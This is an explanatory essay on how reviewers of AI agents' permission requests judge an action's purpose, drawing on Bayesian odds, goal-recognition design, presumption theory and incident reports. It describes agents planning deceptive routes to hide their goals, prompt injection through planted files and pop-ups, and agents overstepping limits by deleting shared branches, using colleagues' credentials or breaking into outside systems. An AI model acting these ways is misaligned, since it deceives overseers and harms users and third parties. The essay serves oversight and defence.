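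Whether the explanation comes from a person or a machine may also matter. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, compared how auditors relied on evidence from a human specialist and from an automated system when evaluating complex estimates. When the explanation was less specific, auditors thought it through less, and their judgments showed signs of algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a system less than a person. "Check storage credentials" is not specific, so it might persuade the administrator less coming from an agent than from a colleague. But the auditors had to trust the specialist before relying on an estimate, whereas the administrator can approve the request without much confidence in the agent's competence.

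## How much an ordinary-looking action reveals about its purpose

How suspicious the administrator should be of the password request depends on how much more often an agent stealing the backups would make it than an agent repairing them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Its simplest form uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

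odds after the action = odds before the action × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an action is under one purpose than under another. For the password request, it is the probability that an agent trying to steal would ask for the file, divided by the probability that an agent making a repair would.

### One request and many

Suppose, using invented figures, that before the agent does anything, the administrator puts the chance of a harmful alternative plan at 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Suppose 90% of agents planning a theft would ask for the password file, and 75% of agents making a repair would too. If the agent asks for the file, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.75, or 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 999. The administrator has learned almost nothing from the request, since the chance of a harmful plan has only risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

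A request to send the password to an unfamiliar outside server is stronger evidence of theft than an ordinary-looking action. If 40% of thieving agents and only 0.2% of repairing agents would make this request, a thieving agent is 200 times as likely to make it as a repairing agent.

| What the administrator sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a harmful plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One request for a password file | 1.2 | 0.12% |
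| Ten independent requests of that kind | 6.2 (1.2 multiplied by itself ten times) | 0.62% |
| One request to send the password to an unfamiliar server | 200 | 17% |

Even after the last of these, the agent probably has no harmful plan, because such plans were so rare to begin with. Whether a 17% chance of a harmful plan justifies stopping to check depends on how much effort the check takes and how bad the harm would be.

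An odd action does not necessarily reveal an agent's purpose. An agent doing repairs would hardly ever open the staff holiday calendar, but if one trying to steal would open it just as rarely, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the administrator should not change their mind.

The figure for ten requests assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once the agent's purpose is fixed, one request does not make the next any more or less likely. Agents rarely work like that. A single decision to investigate the login might lead an agent to open the script's settings, the password file and eight other files that the settings mention. If the first request makes the other nine almost certain under either purpose, those nine add almost no evidence, and the chance of a harmful plan stays near 0.12%.

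Dependence between actions can also make them more revealing together than separately. An agent making a repair might well read the password file, compress a folder or connect to an outside server, but it would seldom do all three in a row. A reviewer who judges each prompt separately finds three small ratios and misses the large ratio for the whole sequence.

Multiplying the ratios for the requests also leaves out the times when an agent could have asked for a password and didn't. On the same invented figures, 10% of thieving agents and 25% of repairing agents would not ask, so each occasion when an agent doesn't ask has a ratio of 0.4 and counts in its favour. If an agent has ten independent occasions to ask and takes eight, counting only the requests gives a 0.43% chance of a harmful plan. Counting all ten occasions gives 0.07%, which is below the administrator's starting estimate. Permission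 prompts show only the requests, so a reviewer who keeps a running total of them will tend to become too suspicious of a busy agent.

### Purposes that are not on the list

An administrator who has thought only of the repair cannot work out a likelihood ratio, because they have no second purpose to compare with it. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) gives Bayes' rule for an observer with a fixed list of possible goals. As in Baker and colleagues' model, the observer scores each goal by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the agent's path. The observer then divides that score by the total for all the goals on the list. If the list has only one goal, its score equals the total, so the observer gives that goal a probability of 100% whatever the agent does.

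The request to send the password to an unfamiliar server would therefore not change this administrator's belief, although it should have raised their estimate of the chance of a harmful plan from 0.10% to 17%. They might assume that the company had moved its storage.

A more careful administrator might reserve some probability for "something else". People tend to reserve too little, according to an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how they showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The students estimated how many of every 100 such failures each cause accounted for.

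One group saw six named causes and a category for all other problems. Two other groups saw "pruned" trees with three of the named causes removed. The researchers told every group that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

| Estimated delays per 100 | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
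|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

People who saw a pruned tree should have given "all other problems" the share that the first group gave it plus the share that group gave the missing causes. Both pruned groups gave it far less and assigned most of the difference to the causes they could see. A second study found the same, and people in it who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. By analogy, a reviewer with only the stated task in mind might overestimate how likely that task is to explain an action and underestimate how often agents go wrong.

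Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, and described them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. But the mechanics did better than that description suggests. With the first pruned tree, they gave "all other problems" 21.5 when it should have been 44.1. They made about 40% of the increase they should have made, compared with 16% for the students, though there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

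Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The main reason was that people did not think of the missing causes, and uncertainty about the categories added to the effect.

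These experiments concerned common faults that most drivers have heard of. Harmful plans are rare, and an administrator who has never seen an agent steal anything has fewer examples to recall, so the omission could be worse. Reserving more probability for "something else" would only partly help, because the administrator would still need to judge how likely the request was given that the agent had some other purpose, which is hard to do when that purpose is unspecified. To learn anything from the request, they need at least one definite alternative, such as copying the backups to an outside server.

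### How long two plans can look the same

A reviewer who does have both plans in mind may still have to wait until the agent does something that fits only one of them. In automated planning, a branch of computer science, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) call the longest possible wait "worst-case distinctiveness" in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*. If all steps are weighted equally, this is the largest number of steps an agent can take before an observer can be sure of its goal.

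For two goals, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, define it as the length of the longest opening sequence that occurs both in a plan for one goal and in a plan for the other. With more than two goals, it is the highest value for any pair. The backup agent's two plans might look like this:

| Step | Repairing the backups | Stealing the backups |
|---|---|---|
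| 1 | Read the backup script | Read the backup script |
| 2 | Read the error log | Read the error log |
| 3 | Read the password file | Read the password file |
| 4 | Log in to the storage service | Log in to the storage service |
| 5 | Report the fault | Copy the backups to an outside server |

The worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If agents followed these plans exactly, each of the first four steps would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance of theft would stay at 1 in 1,000 however closely the administrator studied those steps. Step 5 would reveal whether the agent was stealing. The administrator could still refuse that step if it had its own approval prompt, but not if an earlier approval already covered it.

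Goal recognition design aims to lower worst-case distinctiveness by changing the setting in which the agent works. Keren and colleagues illustrate this with an airport hall that has domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn and show where they are going. A barrier just inside the entrance makes everyone turn immediately, which cuts the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0 without lengthening anyone's walk.

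A company could do something similar by blocking the agent from the password file and giving it a tool that only reports whether the password still works. An agent making the repair would read the script, read the log and use the tool. An agent trying to steal a password would have to look for one somewhere else, so the two plans would differ after two steps instead of four.

This works only if the thieving agent takes the shortest route. It could also use the tool just for show and look for a password later. In the airport example, the worst-case distinctiveness rises to 6 if passengers may take up to two extra steps. The single barrier then makes no difference, and it takes three barriers to reduce the distinctiveness to 0. Keren and colleagues point out that an agent might take a longer route without intending to mislead anyone, or might deliberately follow the best path to another goal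 to hide its own.

Observers also need to see the steps. In a version of the airport where some squares have no sensor, passengers can take one step unnoticed despite the barrier, until the designers add another sensor. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the prompts doesn't see actions that an agent takes under a standing approval. *Goal Recognition Design*, a 2020 survey by the same three researchers, lists possible changes that include improving sensors, removing actions, and restricting the order in which agents can take them.

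The airport differs from the backup job in two ways that matter for design. Pozanco and colleagues require every goal to remain reachable after the changes, as it must for airline passengers. A company has no reason to keep theft possible, and may do better to block transfers to outside servers altogether than to make them visible earlier. According to the survey, worst-case distinctiveness implicitly treats all goals as equally likely, and other researchers have proposed a version that weights each goal by its probability. That weighting would suit an airport, but a theft with a 1 in 1,000 chance would count for almost nothing, however much damage it did.

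Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, tested redesign with real people, who did not move very efficiently. In a simple grid game, a model that assumed people would take the shortest path predicted 71% of their moves, while a model trained on other players' moves predicted 84%. The researchers used the trained model to redesign 30 grids, then recruited 200 more people to play on either original or redesigned grids. On the grids redesigned with the trained model, players heading for different goals made fewer of the same moves, and an algorithm could infer their goals more accurately from part of the path. The experiment did not test whether a human observer would also have recognised the goals sooner.

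### People guessing at a hidden goal

The same methods can help an agent hide its goal. Pozanco and colleagues redesign a grid so that an agent has to take four steps before its goal can become apparent. An agent that cannot change its surroundings can still choose a route that fits several goals for as long as possible.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested whether an agent's route could deceive people about its destination. At the time, research of this kind still mostly involved simple agents on maps. The agents were trained through rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, and the reward was for reaching one of three or five marked destinations. An honest agent took the best route. One deceptive agent chose moves that kept several destinations plausible, and two others mixed progress towards the real destination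 with moves that made little sense for any destination.

The researchers recruited 69 people online and told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each participant saw 38 partial paths, which stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of the route, and estimated how likely each destination was. Their accuracy was close to random after a quarter of the route and improved as they saw more. But even for the honest agent, they did worse than a simple algorithm that compared the path with the best route to each destination. The deceptive agents were better at hiding their destinations when there were five possible destinations than when there were three.

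Early on, participants also misjudged the honest agent, on average giving one of the false destinations a higher probability than the real one. The algorithm never did this. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants, having heard the warning, suspected the honest agent of pretending to go somewhere else. If so, the warning produced false alarms when participants could hardly tell the agents apart.

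Random guessing could also produce this result, without any suspicion. The measure takes a participant's highest rating for a false destination and subtracts their rating of the real one. Someone guessing at random among five destinations will usually rate at least one of the four false ones above the real one. A group that had received no warning would have helped to distinguish suspicion from guessing, but the experiment did not include one. The participants also had little at stake, since they earned four dollars however well they guessed.

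Savas and colleagues ran two larger studies later that year with agents that exaggerated, moving as though they were heading for a decoy before turning towards their real goal. In the first study, 320 people each saw part of one route on a map with two possible goals. The researchers' own method led people to the wrong goal ten times as often as the direct route did, and it misled them for roughly the first half of the journey.

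The second study gave 240 participants two guesses at which of four possible goals was the real one. Against two older methods of deception, many people who missed the real goal on their first guess named it on their second. The second guess helped very little against the new method, which plans a route using a model of how observers infer goals. A reviewer who habitually considers one alternative could have the same trouble. For example, an administrator who wonders whether the agent is stealing the backups may still miss that it is collecting passwords for another system.

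In both papers, the researchers marked the possible goals on the map, as in the maze experiment, so neither paper tested whether people would think of a hidden goal on their own.

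## When it is reasonable to assume the action serves the task

An administrator who looked for a hidden purpose behind every request would get little else done and would almost never find one. Reviewers need some default, and the stated-task presumption may often be a sensible one. Philosophers and legal theorists have long asked when people may take something as true before anyone has established it. Their work was about courts, arguments and everyday decisions, so applying it to AI agents extends it.

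### Acting as if something were true

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out an influential account of presumptions in *On Presumption* (1983), starting from legal rules such as the one that a court treats a person as dead after seven years without news. She describes a presumption as a rule for someone who must act when their decision depends on a fact they do not know. *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?* (Engel, 2021) quotes the rule that, given P, this person should proceed as if Q were true unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe that Q is false. Ullmann-Margalit called the "unless or until" condition the "rebuttal clause".

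Under the stated-task presumption, when an agent with a stated task proposes an action, the reviewer presumes that the action is a means to that task. Even if it is, the reviewer may still have grounds to refuse, because the action could be overeager.

Proceeding as if a presumed fact were true is different from believing it. *Presumptions in argument* (Godden and Siegel, 2011) quotes Ullmann-Margalit's statement that the rule "neither requires nor entitles one to believe" the presumed fact. The rule only allows a person to finish deliberating about the matter at hand. An administrator who believes that the password request serves the repair has no reason to take precautions, but one who only proceeds as if it did can approve the request, block connections to outside servers, and change the password afterwards. Approving this request also doesn't entitle the administrator to treat the agent's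 next one as part of the repair.

Engel thinks Ullmann-Margalit gives evidence too small a role. He argues that a presumption needs at least some connection to evidence, and that a person who presumes something recognises that it may be false. When the journalist Henry Morton Stanley said "Dr Livingstone, I presume?", he had good reason to think he had found the missing explorer, but he was prepared to be wrong. An administrator who has never thought of a second purpose for the password request is not prepared to be wrong about its purpose. By Engel's standard, this administrator has taken the purpose for granted without presuming it.

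### What could justify the default

*El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción* (Matida, 2016) sets out Ullmann-Margalit's three kinds of reason for adopting a presumption. The first is that the presumption is probably true. For example, people missing for seven years are usually dead. The second is that one mistake is worse than its opposite. Courts presume innocence because they would rather acquit the guilty than convict the innocent, and they would presume it even if most defendants were guilty. The third is procedural, based on which starting point will best help people reach a decision. Ullmann-Margalit's example is a rule that presumes a railway was negligent when a passenger is injured.

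It is reasonable to presume that an agent's routine actions serve its stated task, because most of them probably do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers. Anthropic's own model classified the vast majority as low-risk and only 0.8% as irreversible. These classifications concern an action's consequences, not its purpose, but agents would hardly have become so widely used if a large share of their actions served something other than the task.

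An agent's track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an agent has taken 300 actions without doing harm, a standard statistical calculation rules out, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless actions. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm and that the actions are alike, so 30,000 harmless file edits would not show that an agent handles passwords safely.

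A long record is even less informative if the agent's behaviour changes with the stakes. Like the car-menders in Grice's example, a misaligned agent might work properly until it could reach something worth stealing. A hijacked agent may have behaved well until it read the attacker's instructions a minute ago.

Accountability might be another reason to expect good behaviour. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) discusses the argumentation theorist Fred Kauffeld's view that people presume others will do what they ought to, on the grounds that those others would rather do it than face criticism or punishment. This would support trusting a human contractor, who could lose the job or go to prison for stealing the backups, but an agent faces neither risk. Its vendor has a reason to train it well, to protect the vendor's reputation, but an attacker who hijacks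 the agent does not care about that reputation.

Godden and Walton object to Kauffeld's view with the example of a soldier who has a duty to raise the flag at dawn but tends to oversleep. Others may hold him to that duty without predicting that he will raise the flag. A company is likewise entitled to an agent that keeps to its task and may complain if the agent strays, but this entitlement does not make straying less likely.

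Whether to presume that an action serves the task depends partly on whether wrongly approving it would be worse than wrongly refusing it. Bodlović (2022), in *Presumptions in argumentation*, gives the example of someone leaving home when the chance of rain is 50%. With no time to find out more, they should act as if it will rain, because carrying an umbrella for nothing is a smaller mistake than getting soaked. If an agent wants to edit a file under version control, a wrongly approved edit takes perhaps a minute to undo, while wrongly refusing it holds up the work. If the agent wants to copy the backups to an outside server, wrongly approving is by far the worse mistake. A reviewer therefore has reason to presume that the edit serves the task and that the copying does not, even if the agent is equally likely to be on task in both cases.

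"Innocent until proven guilty" is a poor guide to approving an agent's actions. Courts accept some wrongful acquittals because a wrongful conviction gravely harms a person, whereas wrongly refusing an agent's request usually causes a delay.

The need to decide is little reason by itself to assume that the action serves the task. A permission prompt holds up the work until somebody answers it, but Ullmann-Margalit observed, as Godden and Walton report, that needing an answer does not indicate which answer to adopt. She intended presumptions for people whose deliberation is stuck, and the administrator usually isn't stuck, because they can open the backup log or offer the agent a narrower action than the one it requested.

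### Who has to produce the evidence

Godden and Walton explain presumptions through the burden of proof, the responsibility for supporting a claim with reasons. Normally, whoever asserts something has to support it. A presumption reverses this, so that anyone who rejects the claim has to give a reason. Godden and Walton list four ways to defeat a presumption, and say who bears the burden in each. Applied to the password request, they might look like this:

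| What the reviewer challenges | Example | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that gives rise to the presumption | Does this request come from the agent that was given the backup job? | Whoever relies on the presumption |
| The general rule | Do agents usually keep to their task when they handle passwords? | Whoever relies on the presumption |
| The rule's application to this case | Has this agent just read a web page that an outsider could have edited? | The objector |
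| The presumed claim itself | Is the log free of login errors, so that the repair would not need the password? | The objector |

A successful challenge removes the presumption but does not prove its opposite. Godden and Siegel compare the presumption to a bubble that bursts once somebody produces evidence against the presumed claim, after which the claim needs support like any other. An administrator who finds no login error in the log can therefore withhold approval because the agent's purpose is now in question, without having to show that the agent is stealing. How much evidence it takes to remove a presumption depends on its grounds. Godden and Walton think weakly grounded presumptions should be easy to remove, whereas the presumption of innocence should survive considerable evidence against it.

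In a court or a debate, an opponent has a reason to look for contrary evidence. At a permission prompt, the reviewer who relies on the presumption is also the only person who can challenge it. The problem is worse because, as Ullmann-Margalit noted, a lack of evidence can be enough to trigger a presumption, but only evidence can rebut it. If the administrator never opens the log, the presumption stands, however weak it is. The rebuttal clause protects reviewers only if they sometimes look for evidence, which takes time.

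### When a check is worth its cost

How sure the administrator needs to be before approving depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. *Inductive Risk* makes this point about scientific hypotheses. More evidence reduces uncertainty, but evidence alone cannot establish that the uncertainty is low enough.

Suppose a check is reliable, meaning that it always exposes a harmful action and never stops a harmless one. It is then worth making when:

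probability of harm × loss > cost of checking

The administrator's chance of facing a harmful plan after the password request was 0.12%, on the invented figures used earlier. If a check takes about a dollar's worth of the administrator's time, the result depends on what the company could lose:

| Possible loss | Expected loss without a check | Is a $1 check worth making? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.12 | No |
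| $833 | $1.00 | It breaks even |
| $10,000 | $12.00 | Yes |

With $10,000 at stake, the administrator would be wrong to approve the request without checking, even though there is a 99.88% chance that the agent is on task. Over 1,000 such requests, the company could expect to lose about $12,000 if nobody checked, while checking them all would cost $1,000.

The request for the password file hardly affects this decision. Before the agent made it, the chance of a harmful plan was 0.10% and the expected loss was already $10, more than the $1 cost of a check. A request to send the password to an unfamiliar server raised the chance to 17%, which would justify the check even if only $100 were at stake.

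In practice the administrator does not know the probability of harm. They can instead divide the cost of the check by the possible loss to find the probability at which checking breaks even. For a $1 check and a $10,000 loss, that is 1 in 10,000. The administrator should check unless they have good reason to think the risk is lower. A clean record would be a good enough reason only if it included about 30,000 similar requests.

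Real checks miss some harmful actions and stop some harmless ones. If the check catches only half of the thefts, its expected benefit at $10,000 falls from $12 to $6. If it also wrongly stops 2% of harmless requests, and each stoppage costs $50 in delay, false alarms add about $1 to the cost of each check. The check is still worth making at $10,000, but at $1,000 it would cost $2 for an expected benefit of 60 cents. Asking the agent why it wants the password may be the cheapest check, but it could be almost worthless, because an agent planning a theft can also give a good answer.

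The rule also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10,000. A company that could not survive the larger loss should check more often than the rule recommends.

### What should suspend the default

Reviewers will not do this calculation at every prompt, so they need signs that an action deserves a check. Four are especially useful: the action cannot be undone, it involves access the task does not need, it sends data out of the user's control, or it comes soon after the agent has read untrusted content.

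The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance calls for meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, and puts reversibility and risk containment before efficiency. CyberScoop reports that, under the guidance, system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify its own request as routine.

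Irreversible effects suspend the default because a wrong assumption does more harm when the user can't limit the loss afterwards. They are not evidence that the agent has left its task, so they would not satisfy Ullmann-Margalit's rebuttal clause. Whether an action is irreversible can depend on circumstances that the command does not show. A command that discards changes to a project is harmless if there are no unsaved changes, and Anthropic gives its automated reviewer the project's current state before such a command runs. Reading a file that contains a password is irreversible even though it alters nothing, because once the agent has seen the password, the administrator can only change it.

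If the task does not need the access, the reviewer has no task-related reason to approve it, even if they don't suspect theft. Refusing a request for the staff holiday calendar, for example, would not hinder the repair. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the six agencies recommend strict privilege controls and warn that giving agents too much access makes a security breach more likely and more damaging. The password request is a borderline case, since the agent could perhaps test the password without seeing it.

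Data that leaves the user's control is hard to get back, and a reviewer can learn more from where it is going than from the action itself. In Anthropic's example, a "push", which uploads code to a shared repository, can be routine or a leak depending on where the code ends up. The company's automated reviewer therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It is also designed never to approve an action that sends a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

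Recent contact with untrusted content matters because of prompt injection. *Meta's Agents Rule of Two* lists three properties: an agent can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, such as human approval. A backup agent that can read the password and connect to outside servers has two of the properties, and it gains the third if it looks up an error message on a public web page.

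After the agent has read the web page, its assigned task is a less reliable guide to what it is doing, although reading the page does not show that the agent has changed course. Reading the page has the effect of an undercutting defeater, the philosophical term for something that weakens the connection between evidence and a conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. In Bodlović's example, a person who learns that a weather website is playing an April Fool's joke can no longer rely on its forecast, but has learned nothing about whether it will rain. Starting a new session removes the page from the text the agent works from. That would not help against a misaligned agent, which can pursue its own goal without reading anything from outside.

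### Whether checking defeats the point of delegating

People use agents to avoid supervising every step, and a suspicious reviewer could lose that benefit. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced automated approval, that asking about every file change and command was safe but kept users from starting a large task and walking away. People also extend this kind of trust to one another. In *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, Crummey (2025) suggests that when a friend fails to turn up for coffee, one should probably presume that the friend forgot, not that they stayed away to humiliate anyone.

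The objection is right about indiscriminate checking. *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability* reproduces a later passage in which Ullmann-Margalit suggested a way to judge a default. She wrote that to defend a presumption is to defend the belief that following it will bring better results in the long run than following its opposite. The checking rule makes this comparison possible. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions and that 8 of them are irreversible, the share Anthropic found. Suppose also that an irreversible action could cost the company $10,000 and any other action $100, that each action has a 0.12% chance of being harmful, and that a reliable check costs $1.

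| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Check no actions | $0 | $215 | $215 |
| Check only the irreversible actions | $8 | $119 | $127 |

On these figures, checking every action is worse than checking none. Checking only the irreversible ones is best, and it lets the agent take the other 992 without interruption. Checking also doesn't have to express distrust, since an administrator can look at where a password is going without believing that the agent is stealing it.

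The reply is less reassuring for work in which most actions could do serious damage. If all 1,000 actions put $10,000 at risk, checking them all would cost $1,000, while the expected loss from checking none would be $12,000. The company should check every action, so delegating the work saves it less time. Anthropic found that overall risk was low, but nearly half of the actions it measured were in software engineering, and it warns that the overall figure may obscure rarer and more dangerous uses.

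Some users have found another way to keep the benefit of delegation. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That approach suits mistakes that a user can notice and undo, but it would not help an administrator who interrupted the agent just after it had sent the password to an outside server.

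## How the assumption fails with overeager, hijacked and misaligned agents

A reviewer can be wrong to approve an action even after correctly judging that it serves the stated task. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions, and in two of them, overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the agent is working on its task the whole time.

| Why the agent does something dangerous | Does the action serve the stated task? | What the reviewer would need to know |
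|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | Yes | Whether the user, or whoever owns the thing affected, allowed this step |
| Honest mistake | The agent means it to | Whether the agent has its facts right, such as who owns the file it wants to delete |
| Prompt injection | No, though the agent may carry on with the task as well | What the agent has read, and whether the step comes from the user's request or from that material |
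| Misalignment | Not necessarily | What else the agent is pursuing, which a permission prompt does not show |

### Relevant but not authorised

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a Git repository that can exist on the user's own computer, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. A reviewer who asked whether the command served the task would have said yes, because cleaning up old branches means deleting them. But the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the command was irreversible.

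The agent that hit a login error and went looking for other credentials was also trying to finish its job. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks such searches because the credentials may exist for some other task. Suppose the storage password has expired and the backup agent finds a colleague's password in another script. Logging in with it would help the repair and get tonight's backup done, but the administrator also needs to ask whether anyone has given the agent permission to use the colleague's account.

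Imagining what other plans the agent might have does not help here, because it has none. The administrator could rule out theft completely and still approve an action that nobody had authorised.

Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to decide whether the user authorised an action, a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. A person who applied this test to every step would stop most useful work, since users want agents to choose steps they haven't named. Anthropic avoids this problem by exempting routine actions, such as reading files and editing the project, from this review.

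Reviewers who do look for authorisation can infer permission that the user never gave. Anthropic examined overeager actions that its automated reviewer had let through, and in most of them the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the code's history. In other cases, it gave too much weight to one earlier approval of a similar action. A person could make the same mistake. An administrator who let the agent read the storage password ten minutes ago may feel that they have already dealt with the question of passwords.

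A reviewer can authorise an action by approving it at a permission prompt. If the agent asks to delete the branches on the server, and the user understands which copies these are and agrees, the agent has not overstepped. But this works only if the reviewer has the right to allow the action. The administrator can let the agent use the backup password, but probably not a colleague's.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, applies the same distinction to much larger incidents. During security tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for information to help them with the test. Raftari points out that the break-in was connected to their assigned goal but went outside the environment they had permission to work in. In tests of Google's Gemini, the model entered the systems of three real organisations,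 one with a guessed password and two with credentials from public repositories. Raftari notes that the availability of those credentials did not authorise Gemini to use them.

### Honest mistakes about the facts

Another user in Anthropic's log told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared computing cluster. The agent looked through the jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Asking the agent about its purpose would not have exposed the problem, because it could have sincerely replied that it was cancelling the user's job. The reviewer needed to know who owned the job, and the cluster's records were a better source for that than the agent.

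Sometimes the mistake is in the task description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A reviewer with the same instructions would have had good reason to see each attack as part of the exercise. To discover the error, they would have had to check whether the target belonged to the test.

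The false instructions do not excuse everything the models did. According to Raftari, Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to achieve a narrow goal. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

One of the four incidents dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left some out. In the roughly seven months between, the models' record looked better than it was. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe.

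### Harm from a harmless request

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested what agents do when the user's request is innocent. Their benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks on an isolated desktop computer. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a link to a fake login page that collects passwords. In the other 141, carrying out the request causes the harm, for instance when the agent forwards a document containing confidential credentials to an outsider.

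| System | Tasks in which the agent caused harm |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus, alone | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, alone | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, planning the work and carrying it out as two agents | 91% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, carrying out steps planned by GPT-5 | 93% |

The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm, so the harm rate for a single run would be lower. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

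In OS-Blind, agents caused harm far less often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious. The agents' safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely again, even when the danger appeared later. A reviewer who decides at the outset that a task is harmless, and interprets every later step accordingly, could make the same mistake. OS-Blind did not test people, who might do better on parts of it. Ding and colleagues note that fake login pages and pop-ups are often obvious to people. However, a reviewer would have to see the screen to notice them, and many permission prompts show only a line of text.

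The two-agent systems did worse partly because neither agent's instructions had to include all the relevant information. An orchestrator model splits the task into subtasks and gives them to a second model, which may see nothing else. When Ding and colleagues joined the subtasks together and showed them to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it could not work out what the user had originally wanted.

A reviewer who sees only a subtask also cannot tell whether the user wanted the action. If the subtask reads "send this folder to the following address", sending the folder serves it, so the stated-task presumption is true even if the user never wanted the folder sent. Anthropic found the same problem with its automated reviewer. In the second agent's session, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the work looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs a check when the orchestrator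 delegates the subtask, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's request.

### Why a hijacked agent still appears to be on task

When an agent has been hijacked, the assumption is false, but nothing the reviewer normally looks at has changed. The user's request is still at the top of the conversation, unaltered. The attacker's instruction is in material the agent has read, and a reviewer who doesn't read that material won't see the instruction. The agent may also continue its assigned work, in which case many of its later actions will serve the task.

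The planted instruction may also come with a reason that suits the task. In an example from Anthropic, a file contains an instruction to send the project's settings, which can include passwords, to a web address "for validation". A reviewer who knows the agent is setting up a project could easily accept validation as a step in the setup. OS-Blind included 50 tasks in which a pop-up gave the agent a misleading instruction written to fit its current task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted the pop-up at least once in 94% of them, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%.

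Asking whether the user authorised an action is useful here because a reviewer can answer that without detecting the attack. Anthropic's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files the agent has read. It can still block the agent from sending the settings to an outside address, because the user never asked for that.

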